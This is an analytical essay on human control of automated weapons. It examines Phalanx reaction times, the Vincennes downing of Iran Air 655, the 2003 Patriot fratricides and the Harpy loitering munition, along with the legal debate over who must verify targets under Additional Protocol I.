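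The crew's most important choice, made before the missile appears, is when to let the gun fire without an order. This should depend on how likely an attack is and whether friendly aircraft will be flying nearby. The US Army also uses Phalanx on land against rockets and mortar shells, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, the speaker who described the Army's system, C-RAM, said that its computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones in which the gun will attack once someone activates it. The bullets destroy themselves if they miss. The speaker said that the system operates only for limited periods and that there had been no reports of collateral damage in 11 years. This record is encouraging, but it comes from someone presenting the weapon, and accidents are fairly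 easy to avoid at a base that knows what is flying around it.

According to RTX, the latest version of Phalanx, Block 1B, adds an infrared camera and control stations so that operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it. These help mainly against helicopters, drones and small fast boats. A boat doing 40 knots takes about four minutes to cover 5 km, which gives an operator time to check it, and it might be carrying fishermen. Software can therefore identify missiles while a person identifies boats on the same mount.

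### How long a person has

The Earth's curvature hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is close. If the radar is *h* metres above the water and the missile flies at *m* metres, the radar can first detect it at roughly 4.1 × (√*h* + √*m*) kilometres. A radar at 20 metres can detect a missile at 3 metres from about 25 km away. The missile covers that distance in 83 seconds at 300 m/s, slightly below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 800 m/s.

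People get only part of this time. Suppose the system needs 10 seconds to detect the missile and establish a reliable track, and the gun must open fire by the time the missile is 2 km away. If the missile comes into the radar's view at distance *D* and flies at speed *v*, people have (*D* − 2 km)/*v* − 10 seconds to decide.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight at 25 km to impact | 83 s | 31 s |
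| From first sight at 25 km until the missile is 2 km away | 77 s | 29 s |
| Left for people after 10 s of detecting and tracking | 67 s | 19 s |
| Left for people if the radar first sees the missile at 10 km | 17 s | 0 s |

In 67 seconds an operator can look at the track, check whether it has answered an identification query, ask a colleague about friendly aircraft on that bearing and get the captain's approval. There might also be time for one radio warning. The longer warnings that the Vincennes broadcast in 1988 ran to about 50 words, which would take about 20 seconds to read aloud, and the crew would still have to wait for a reply. In 19 seconds an operator who is already watching can check the screen and press a button. Neither period is long enough for the two minutes of questions that the commander asked in the launcher strike, so anyone who wants to weigh the risk to civilians must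 do so before switching the gun to automatic. If four missiles arrive together and one operator takes them in turn, the operator has 17 seconds per missile instead of 67, or less than 5 instead of 19.

Giving the operator a veto instead of a power of approval changes what the gun does if the operator has not decided in time, though it gives the operator no more time to decide. With a veto the gun fires, whereas a gun that needs approval holds fire and the missile hits the ship. Firing is clearly the better default in open sea with no friendly or civilian aircraft nearby, but it may not be near a busy airway.

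### Iran Air 655

The Vincennes had much more time. Its radar detected Iran Air 655 at 47 nautical miles (87 km), and its captain decided to fire about seven minutes later. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes, which recorded the tracks and the buttons operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. He did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage.

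On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At about 06:47 GMT an Airbus A300 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and the Iranian air force used. An operator labelled the Airbus "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for aircraft coming from Iran. The sailor responsible for identification checked the airline timetable, which probably did not help because the flight was 27 minutes late.

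At about 06:50 the same sailor saw a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14. The code had almost certainly come from an aircraft other than the airliner. His indicator picked up replies from one area at a time, which he had to move by hand, and he had left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground.

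A minute later the Vincennes told its task force headquarters that it would fire on the F-14 at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. An officer in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directed the ship in combat, called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show that he had heard. Nobody else disputed the F-14 label.

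Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. But as it came closer, the petty officer who relayed track information repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people aboard.

Fogarty's findings show how far the crew's picture had drifted from the ship's own data.

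| | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A civilian code throughout | A military code, seen briefly and linked to F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing, from 11,000 feet at 15 miles to nearly 13,000 at launch | Descending; several remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | About 445 to 450 knots |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | Off the line that airliners usually followed, and turning to attack |

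A human was in the loop. Rogers approved the attack after headquarters had agreed to it, and the system did not assign a guidance radar to the target until an officer had completed an authorisation sequence. The tapes show another operator pressing the request button more than 20 times while that officer pressed the wrong keys. All these approvals worked as designed, but none of them corrected the misidentification of the aircraft.

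In Boyd's terms, the crew's observation was mostly sound but their orientation failed. Navy medical experts whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a story unconsciously reject or distort data that do not fit it. The petty officer reported a falling altitude while the numbers on his console should have been rising. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but passed the report on. He later told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he considered reliable. The ship's air controller remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but Fogarty concluded that the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

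The psychological explanation is plausible but not established. The experts arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and Fogarty considered two simpler possibilities, that in the excitement the petty officer read out ranges that listeners took for altitudes, or that he confused the two numbers on his screen. The equipment also made the mistake easier. The large displays in front of the captain could not show altitude, so he could not see at a glance whether the aircraft was climbing. The indicator's design helped produce the misleading military code. "Human error despite correct data" is a fair summary only if "correct data" means what the computer had recorded, not what people could readily see.

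Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He pointed out that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have faced an "assumed hostile" aircraft that was heading for them and ignoring warnings. An attacker could also use a civilian transponder code, and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. On Crowe's account, the misperception mattered less than the rule that treated the aircraft as hostile until evidence showed it was harmless, because no such evidence arrived in time.

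Crowe is right that the rule was dangerous, since much of the apparent evidence of a threat would have looked the same for an airliner. Both an attacker and an airline pilot who was not listening to the distress frequency would be silent. Some of the warnings were also addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot might not have realised they were meant for him. But Rogers had already held fire once because the ship had detected no radar emissions to confirm the threat, and he might have done so again if he had known that the aircraft was climbing.

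The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, followed the same track and judged it no threat, because it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and his crew had detected no emissions from the aircraft. Some of his sailors thought it was a pilgrim flight. The Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for it, so the comparison with the Vincennes is imperfect, but it shows that people could read the same radar data differently.

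The inquiry found no culpable conduct and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that one officer drew criticism for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. In a memorandum, the US Department of Defense then ordered Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure. Because the US military was investigating itself, its exoneration of the crew should be treated with more caution than its findings about the data, which reflected badly on the ship.

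### The two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army fielded in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews used it against ballistic missiles. The crews had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers show their conclusions to the crew as icons on a screen. They also exchange coded signals with friendly aircraft, a procedure known as identification friend or foe (IFF).

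Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. As the aircraft began its descent, the battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried the track by IFF, received no answer and launched a missile.

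The software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad, to cover the many types of such missile, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The British board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had also failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery could query an encrypted IFF code but had not loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used. Loading it might have helped, but if the Tornado's IFF had lost power, it might not have answered that query either. The landing procedures also did not take account of where the Patriots were or which way their missiles pointed.

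The Ministry of Defence also lists "autonomous" operation as a cause, referring to the battery's limited contact with other units rather than to autonomy in the critical functions. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The British summary says the crew launched the missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, says that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that crews learned to trust the software. It considered this design necessary for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles.

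On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Much less is public about this shootdown than about the Tornado's, because the Army's board reports and the full Defense Science Board report are secret. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not settle whether a soldier or the software gave the final command to launch.

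Sources also disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, gives less than 10 seconds. The figures may cover different periods, such as the whole approach and the final prompt to engage. The British figure seems more reliable, since it comes from a board that had the crew's statements, and Hawley mentions his only in passing. A crew can do little in 10 seconds except accept or reject the symbol, but with a minute they could have called the neighbouring battery or waited. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

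Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised on generic threats instead of false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to track everything in the air. Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information never reached the training courses, and users went on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's board called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

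US Central Command's investigation of the Tornado shootdown nevertheless found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This is consistent with the criticism of the crew's training, because the procedures taught them to rely on a classification that the Army had reason to doubt.

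### What changed afterwards

The British board recommended research into IFF failures and closer coordination between flight planners and airspace controllers. The head of RAF Strike Command added that the Tornado's cockpit should warn of every kind of IFF failure, and that each aircraft should test its IFF with a control authority after take-off. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations by May 2004. The Defense Science Board wanted the United States to repair its encrypted IFF, set up safe return corridors, share data better between air-defence systems, and give Patriot operators more oversight and control. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success and did not want to abandon automation.

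The Army rewrote much of the software and tried out a larger command post, which Hawley compares with the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser such as the Vincennes. The post was meant to give the people who decide whether to fire a fuller picture than two soldiers in a van could have. In the 2006 test of these changes, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. Hawley had warned beforehand that the test unit was completing its training sessions without reaching the required standard. The test is good evidence that new software and a new layout are not enough by themselves, but the unit's inadequate training makes it hard to judge the command post from the results. Hawley also reports that the Army had begun to revise its training to emphasise active thinking over drills.

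### Where each chain failed

| Function | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking | Software, accurately | Software tracked the aircraft, but IFF brought no reply | Software; few public details |
| Identifying | People, wrongly, as an F-14 | Software, wrongly, as an anti-radiation missile; the crew accepted it | Software, wrongly, as a ballistic missile |
| Selecting, in the narrow sense | The captain, with headquarters' agreement | The crew, under self-defence rules | Unclear from public accounts |
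| Attacking | The captain turned the key, and the missiles hit | The crew launched, and the missile hit | The missiles hit |

In all three cases, the attack went as intended but the target had been misidentified. Requiring a person to order any attack would not have saved the airliner or, according to the British account, the Tornado.

The Vincennes and Patriot errors differed in how they could spread and how people could correct them. On the Vincennes, a few excited people misled one another, and another crew with the same data might have done better. Every Patriot battery with the same software used the same broad criteria, so any aircraft that descended at the wrong angle with a silent transponder was at risk. One software change can correct every battery, but no single change can correct the judgement of every petty officer in the Navy. The military would still have to notice the software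 fault and act on it, which the Army had not done despite its own tests.

When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate classifier can produce a large share of false alarms, which can lead to mistaken attacks. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. If there were 2 million observations and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million, it would have produced two false targets alongside the nine real missiles, so 2 of the 11 alarms, or 18%, would have been wrong. By Hawley's count, 18% of American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, but the two percentages match only because of the numbers chosen for this example.

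Hawley's count also suggests that the software deserved more trust for some targets than for others. Crews engaged ten tracks that it had classified as ballistic missiles, and nine were genuine. The only track they engaged that it had classified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. These numbers are too small to give a reliable error rate, and they leave out alarms on which nobody fired. Still, the software's record with ballistic missiles gave crews no reason to trust it to identify other kinds of weapon.

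### Whether a supervisor with a veto is in control

Militaries often respond to concerns about automatic weapons by saying that a human supervisor can stop them. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) says that such a supervisor needs, at an absolute minimum, awareness of the situation, enough time and a means of intervening. It also warns that supervision does not solve every problem, because supervisors are prone to automation bias, may not know what is happening, and can feel less responsible when a machine carries out the act.

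The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have declined to launch and may have had a minute to decide, but they lacked information. Their computer showed an incoming missile, the IFF query gave them no reason to doubt it, and their link to headquarters was poor. A Phalanx operator facing an 800 m/s missile, by contrast, may know exactly what is happening but have only a few seconds to intervene.

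The value of a supervisor's veto depends on what the supervisor knows beyond what the computer displays. Of the 11 American Patriot engagements, nine were against missiles and two were against friendly aircraft. A supervisor who stops a false engagement with probability *q* and wrongly stops a real one with probability *r* would, on average, prevent 2*q* attacks on friendly aircraft and let 9*r* missiles through. Someone who knows only what the computer displays cannot tell the two kinds apart, so *q* and *r* are equal. Vetoing one engagement in ten would then prevent 0.2 shootdowns and let 0.9 missiles through. Such a supervisor does better never to use the veto unless a shootdown is more than 4.5 times as bad as a missile getting through. If better information raised *q* to 0.8 and lowered *r* to 0.02, the supervisor would prevent 1.6 shootdowns and let 0.18 missiles through.

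The crews' deference was therefore more reasonable than the phrase "blind trust" suggests. Telling them to be sceptical would have achieved little without separate evidence, such as a flight plan, a working link to headquarters or knowledge of how the software tended to fail. The Register's article includes an anecdote in which a technical representative from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" and the crew took notice. This is weak evidence, but the representative apparently knew something that the crew's screen did not show.

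The same problem arises when a supervisor oversees people. Crist says Rogers practised "command by negation", in which subordinates acted unless he objected. Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare officer's spoken reports about the aircraft. He had more than a veto, because he had to turn the key himself. But his decision depended on an identification he had not checked, and could hardly have checked while fighting the boats.

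On this evidence, a supervisor with a veto controls the decision only when they can tell from other information that the proposed target is wrong and have time to act. Otherwise, the veto may still be useful for switching off a plainly malfunctioning weapon.

### The case that automation prevents human error

The Vincennes shootdown complicates the case for having people make these identifications, which the Patriot shootdowns seem to support. According to Fogarty's report to the US Department of Defense, Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from the ship's command and decision system. Frightened crew members remembered a dive that never happened, and the system's data showed no such dive. People misidentify targets in other settings too. In the 2003 war, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site, and was lucky to kill nobody.

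Human caution can also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. The memory of that attack was one of the pressures on Rogers a year later. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles in Iraq also favours automation. Its units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or casualties. The Defense Science Board acknowledged, however, that these missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991.

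The Vincennes shootdown is a good argument for automation, but a narrower one than it looks. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of an aircraft, so the crew did not overrule a correct identification by the machine. An automatic version of the system might not have shot down the airliner if its programmers had set it to hold fire on climbing aircraft with civilian codes. But it would have shot the airliner down if they had programmed it to follow the standing order, which treated an aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy, and to fire on one that kept approaching and ignored warnings. Automation removes the errors that people make under stress but keeps those they made when they wrote the target profile. The flaws in Patriot's anti-radiation criteria presumably arose in this second way.

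Software can also catch human errors without taking over the attack. A program could compare what the crew reports about a track with what the sensors record, and raise an alarm if an officer reports a descent while the altitude is rising. Crowe made a similar proposal in 1988, when he asked the Navy to consider showing on the large displays whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. This would have automated a small part of identification and left the firing key with the captain. It is unclear whether Rogers would have looked at it while gunboats filled his screen.

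## Harpy: a munition that finds its own radar targets

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), goes out to look for targets, whereas Phalanx and Patriot wait for something to fly towards them. Harpy is a loitering munition, a pilotless aircraft that circles over an area until it finds an air-defence radar and then dives into it with a warhead. According to IAI's sales brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), it "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys enemy radar targets" and is fully autonomous. IAI claims more than 40 years of operational experience with this kind of weapon, so the legal questions it raises are older than the current debate about AI.

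### How Harpy finds a radar

A radar transmits radio waves, and anyone with a suitable receiver can use them to locate it. Harpy carries such a receiver, called a seeker. A crew launches the munition from a canister on land or on a ship, and IAI advertises that the crew does not need to know where the target is. Harpy flies to an area the crew has set and circles there.

According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, the seeker constantly searches along and across the flight path. When it picks up a suspicious signal, Harpy compares it with a stored library of hostile emitters. The library holds a target profile for each type of radar, made up of features that distinguish it, such as its frequency and the timing of its pulses. Harpy then ranks the threat. If the signal matches, Harpy dives almost vertically, homes in on the signal, and detonates just above the radar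 to do as much damage as possible to the antenna and nearby facilities. If the radar stops transmitting first, Harpy can abort the dive and go back to circling. If it finds no radar, it destroys itself over a designated area.

A radar crew can therefore protect themselves by switching the radar off. This still helps the attacker, because a radar that is off cannot guide missiles at aircraft. However, the attacker may not know afterwards whether Harpy destroyed the radar or its crew switched it off.

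A crew normally fires an ordinary anti-radiation missile at a radar they have already found, and the missile arrives soon afterwards. According to a description Sari cites, Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles (480 km). He also points out that the two kinds of weapon overlap, because a missile set to attack any radar of a certain type within a search area does much the same job as Harpy. The same missile could therefore count as autonomous on one mission and not on the next, depending on how the crew set it.

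*Loitering Munitions* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2017) lists nine countries as reported users, buyers or developers of Harpy or the related munition Harop, including China, India and Turkey. The list is a poor measure of how widely autonomous munitions have spread, because it does not separate the two and an operator can guide Harop by camera. *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* (Lappin) describes a third model that combines Harpy's radar homing with Harop's camera guidance. IAI markets the Mini Harpy as both fully autonomous and able to keep a person in the loop.

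### What people decide before launch

| | People, before launch | Harpy, after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of target | Hostile air-defence radars | |
| Match | The signatures in the library and how closely a signal must fit | Whether a particular signal fits |
| Place | The boundaries of the search area | The point it dives on |
| Time | When to launch and how long the search may last | The moment of attack |
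| Individual radar | | Which matching radar to attack |
| Use of force | Whether to launch | Whether to dive or abort |

The commander who launches Harpy knows that it may destroy a radar of a certain type, somewhere in the area, within the next few hours. In the crewed strike on a missile launcher described earlier, an analyst identified the truck, a commander approved the attack, and an aircrew checked the scene before releasing the bomb. Sari notes that with a weapon like Harpy, a positive match serves as validation and approval, so one comparison of signals replaces those judgements about the individual target. That also makes it hard to say where identifying a target ends and selecting it begins, and diplomats at the United Nations have argued over this for years.

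A signature shows what type of radar is transmitting, but not who owns it. Countries buy radars from the same manufacturers, so the enemy, a neutral neighbour and an ally may all operate the same model. If they do, the search area has to include the enemy's radars and exclude the others. Its boundaries are then part of how the target is identified, and a mistake in drawing them is as serious as a wrong entry in the library.

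The signal also contains no information about the radar's surroundings. If the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a block of flats, Harpy picks up the same pulses as it would if the radar were in an empty field. People must therefore work out before launch who might live or work near any radar that Harpy could find.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection, and that the treaty does not otherwise forbid attacking it. The duty is also part of customary international law, so it also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

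Sari argues that this duty concerns the particular person or object under attack, not the category it belongs to. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not tell an attacker whether the shape on a screen is a launcher or a lorry. He finds the same approach in the case law. In the Dragomir Milošević case, for example, an international appeals chamber refused to judge attacks lawful based on the character of the zones where they took place, and required that military and civilian targets be distinguished case by case. By the same reasoning, a commander whose Harpy hit a civilian radar could not defend the strike merely by showing that most of the search area was military.

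The duty concerns the attacker's conduct rather than the result. The conference that negotiated the treaty rejected a draft that would have required attackers to *ensure* that their targets were military, because delegates thought this unrealistic. An honest mistake after a thorough check may therefore be lawful. What is feasible depends partly on how much danger a force's own people would face in gathering more information, which matters when the target is an air-defence system that shoots down aircraft.

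States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's military manual requires it to be more likely than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Sari argues against a single threshold because the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the harm a misidentification would cause. This is sensible advice for a commander, who can reconsider as the facts change, but it is harder to follow with a munition. Someone has to decide before launch how closely a signal must match, and the munition will apply that setting to every signal it picks up.

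Sari divides verification into four elements. The missile launcher strike contained all of them.

- **Information gathering** is collecting evidence about the possible target and its circumstances. In that strike, a radar aircraft and a drone's camera supplied most of it.
- **Reliability assessment** is judging how far to trust the evidence. The analyst had to consider whether the cylinder on the truck might belong to a fuel tanker or a decoy.
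- **Legal characterisation** is deciding whether something of this kind, used in this way, is a military objective.
- **Individuation** is confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other judgements were about. The aircrew did this when they checked with the drone crew that both were looking at the same truck.

Sari finds only the third of these stated explicitly in Article 57, and derives the others from the ordinary meaning of "verify", the drafting history and military manuals. The division is useful because "the machine verifies the target" could otherwise mean anything from reading a sensor to making a legal judgement.

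### Who verifies the target

Sari applies the four elements to two configurations, one modelled on Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. The SPICE-250 has a camera and software that learns in advance what a type of target looks like. In standard use, the pilot chooses a target type and assigns a target to each bomb. Rafael says the users' own policies and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target.

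Sari's second configuration goes further than this standard use. He imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for two kinds of target, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, with no prior information about their locations. It classifies the objects it detects, ranks the matches if there are several, divides its attack among them, and tracks each chosen object until impact.

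| Element | Modelled on Harpy | Modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People build the signature library; the munition detects signals | People build the visual profiles; the weapon's camera detects objects |
| Reliability assessment | People set how certain a match must be; the munition tests each signal | People set how certain a match must be; the weapon tests each object |
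| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the software later changes its own profiles |
| Individuation | The munition | The weapon, which must also keep track of the object until impact |

Both weapons individuate the target, but Sari thinks Harpy does less of the work. Harpy recognises a radar by its emission, the feature that defines the category. The second weapon relies on visual features that an artillery piece, for example, tends to have. A tracked excavator with its arm stretched out might share enough of them to be mistaken for one. The second weapon must also follow its target through smoke or behind trees without confusing it with another vehicle. If its software keeps adjusting its profiles, it may come to accept objects that the operator never approved, which Sari thinks would blur the line between applying a legal judgement and remaking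 it.

Sari's model probably simplifies Harpy's task a little. He says that individuating a target requires no separate judgement about the object's identity, but this is true only if nobody else in the area operates the same type of radar. He also treats ranking several candidates as an extra task of the second weapon, but according to Defense Update, Harpy ranks threats too. Harpy's radio receiver also cannot detect a bus beside the target, which a camera might show. The original Harpy presumably has no camera, since IAI calls the Mini Harpy the world's only loitering munition with both a camera and a radar-homing seeker. Companies have proposed follow-on systems in which one drone searches and another attacks, partly to allow visual identification.

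### When verification has to be complete

The ICRC says that when a weapon will choose its own target, people must finish verifying the target before they activate the weapon. Sari considers this impossible, because the duty to verify concerns a particular object, which nobody has found at that point.

The ICRC starts from the premise that the law of war addresses people, who must judge whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful. Machines may do technical tasks, but a person must decide whether something is a military objective. An autonomous weapon selects its targets alone once activated, so the ICRC concludes that people can make this judgement only before then. It treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. It finds a precedent in the law on landmines, where several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

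Sari objects that a crew launching Harpy has no particular radar to classify. The crew can decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, which completes the legal characterisation, but individuation cannot happen until Harpy has picked up a signal. On his reading, the duty remains unfulfilled until then.

Sari also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones as the ICRC wants. Comparing a signal with a profile to a set level of confidence is a technical task, but it is also part of gathering and assessing information, which Article 57 requires. He argues that if machines may not perform any part of this duty, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC proposes to ban only some of these weapons, so Sari thinks it should give up the claim that legal assessments can never be delegated.

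His other argument rests on the treaty's text. Article 57 places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but does not specify which tools they may use to fulfil it. The treaty's rule that doubtful cases count as civilian does not require a human to judge whether a case is doubtful either. A machine applies that rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a suitable level.

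The ICRC's paper predates Sari's, but it contains the material for a reply. Under the ICRC's approach, the crew must make sure that anything that could trigger a strike, at any time and anywhere in the area, would be a lawful target. If only hostile radars in the area can produce a match, any radar Harpy hits will be hostile, so the crew do not need to classify a radar they have not found or know which one will be hit. This is a middle course between banning autonomous weapons and delegating legal judgement to them, so the choice Sari describes is less strict than he suggests.

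The middle course is demanding, however, because the crew must know about, or be able to rule out, every misleading signal that might appear over several hours. The ICRC itself quotes a study group of the International Law Association, which warned that classifying objects in advance would "negate the obligation to continually validate" a proposed target. The ICRC's position depends heavily on a partial exception for objects that are military by nature, such as military radars and tanks. It makes this exception because their status rarely changes.

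Sari's position also raises a problem, because if verification is still incomplete after launch and only the munition can complete it, no person may be able to carry out a duty that the law places on people. He replies that people remain bound by the law and must verify targets themselves wherever this is feasible and they would be more reliable than the machine. But he would let a machine perform all four elements if it is accurate enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. A commander would then need good evidence of how the machine performs in the place where it will operate, which may be hard to get in a war.

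Proportionality raises the same problem of timing. Sari argues that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage until the target is known, and he sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send what it detects to a person, though this would slow the attack. It could make the assessment itself, which he thinks current AI cannot do. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful in battle. With a radar seeker alone, Harpy cannot use either of the last two methods because it cannot detect civilians nearby. Unless it can send a person more than the radar signal, the crew must limit the risk before launch by choosing an area where few or no civilians are near any radar. In practice, this is close to what the ICRC recommends.

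The ICRC does allow a force that launches loitering munitions at many radars, as part of one attack on an air-defence system, to judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. Destroying a single radar may matter little by itself but help open a gap in radar cover that lets an entire air raid through. This applies only to a finite, coordinated operation, not to whatever an autonomous weapon happens to hit over several hours.

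Both sides also accept that another weapon may sometimes be the right choice. The ICRC says a force cannot excuse a missed precaution by arguing that its autonomous weapon made it impossible, if another weapon would have allowed it. Sari reaches a similar conclusion from the word "feasible". A commander who also has munitions with cameras and a working link to an operator would therefore find it harder to justify sending Harpy over a busy port. Harpy is easier to justify where sending a crewed aircraft to look would probably get the crew killed.

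### How many matches would be false

The dispute is partly about how confident people can be before launch, and a hypothetical calculation helps show what that confidence depends on. Suppose the search area contains *H* hostile radars of the intended type and *N* other emitters, such as weather radars, ships' navigation radars and neutral countries' radars. The munition correctly matches a hostile radar with probability *d* and wrongly matches another emitter with probability *f*. On average, it will produce *dH* true matches and *fN* false ones, so the false share is *fN* / (*fN* + *dH*).

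With 10 hostile radars, a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-match rate, the results are as follows.

| Other emitters | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 50 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 200 | 9.5 | 2 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 9.5 | 20 | 68% |

The munition distinguishes between radars equally well in every row. A commander who knew only its detection and false-match rates could not determine whether a match was likely to be right. IAI's brochure claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but gives neither rate.

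Each Harpy can destroy only one target, so not every match leads to a strike. If it dived on one of the matches at random, the chance of hitting something other than a hostile radar would be about 17% with 200 other emitters and 68% with 2,000. Ranking the matches might lower these chances if false matches tended to fit the profile less closely. Launching 20 munitions would make it much more likely that at least one hits the wrong thing, which is a reason to limit the number of strikes as well as the area.

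The ICRC's standard requires every possible strike to be lawful, so a low average number of false matches is not enough to meet it. With a false-match rate of 1 in 100 and independent errors, 200 other emitters would produce at least one false match 87% of the time. Bringing that below 5% would require a rate of about 1 in 4,000. Article 57 requires only what is feasible, so the ICRC cannot be asking for a weapon that never fails, but a crew that expected two false matches could hardly say it had ruled out unlawful strikes.

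The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. A 1% rate might mean that every emitter has a small chance of causing a mistake, or that one radar model in a hundred matches every time. If a ferry company's navigation radar resembles an entry in the library, every ferry will look like a target on every pass. This kind of error could be worse in a busy strait, but easier to prevent. People can record the emitters in the area beforehand, test the library against them, and remove the entry or redraw the area if one matches. The ICRC says that activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what else could trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, so a Harpy crew would seem to need at least this kind of survey.

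### Limits on area, duration and target type

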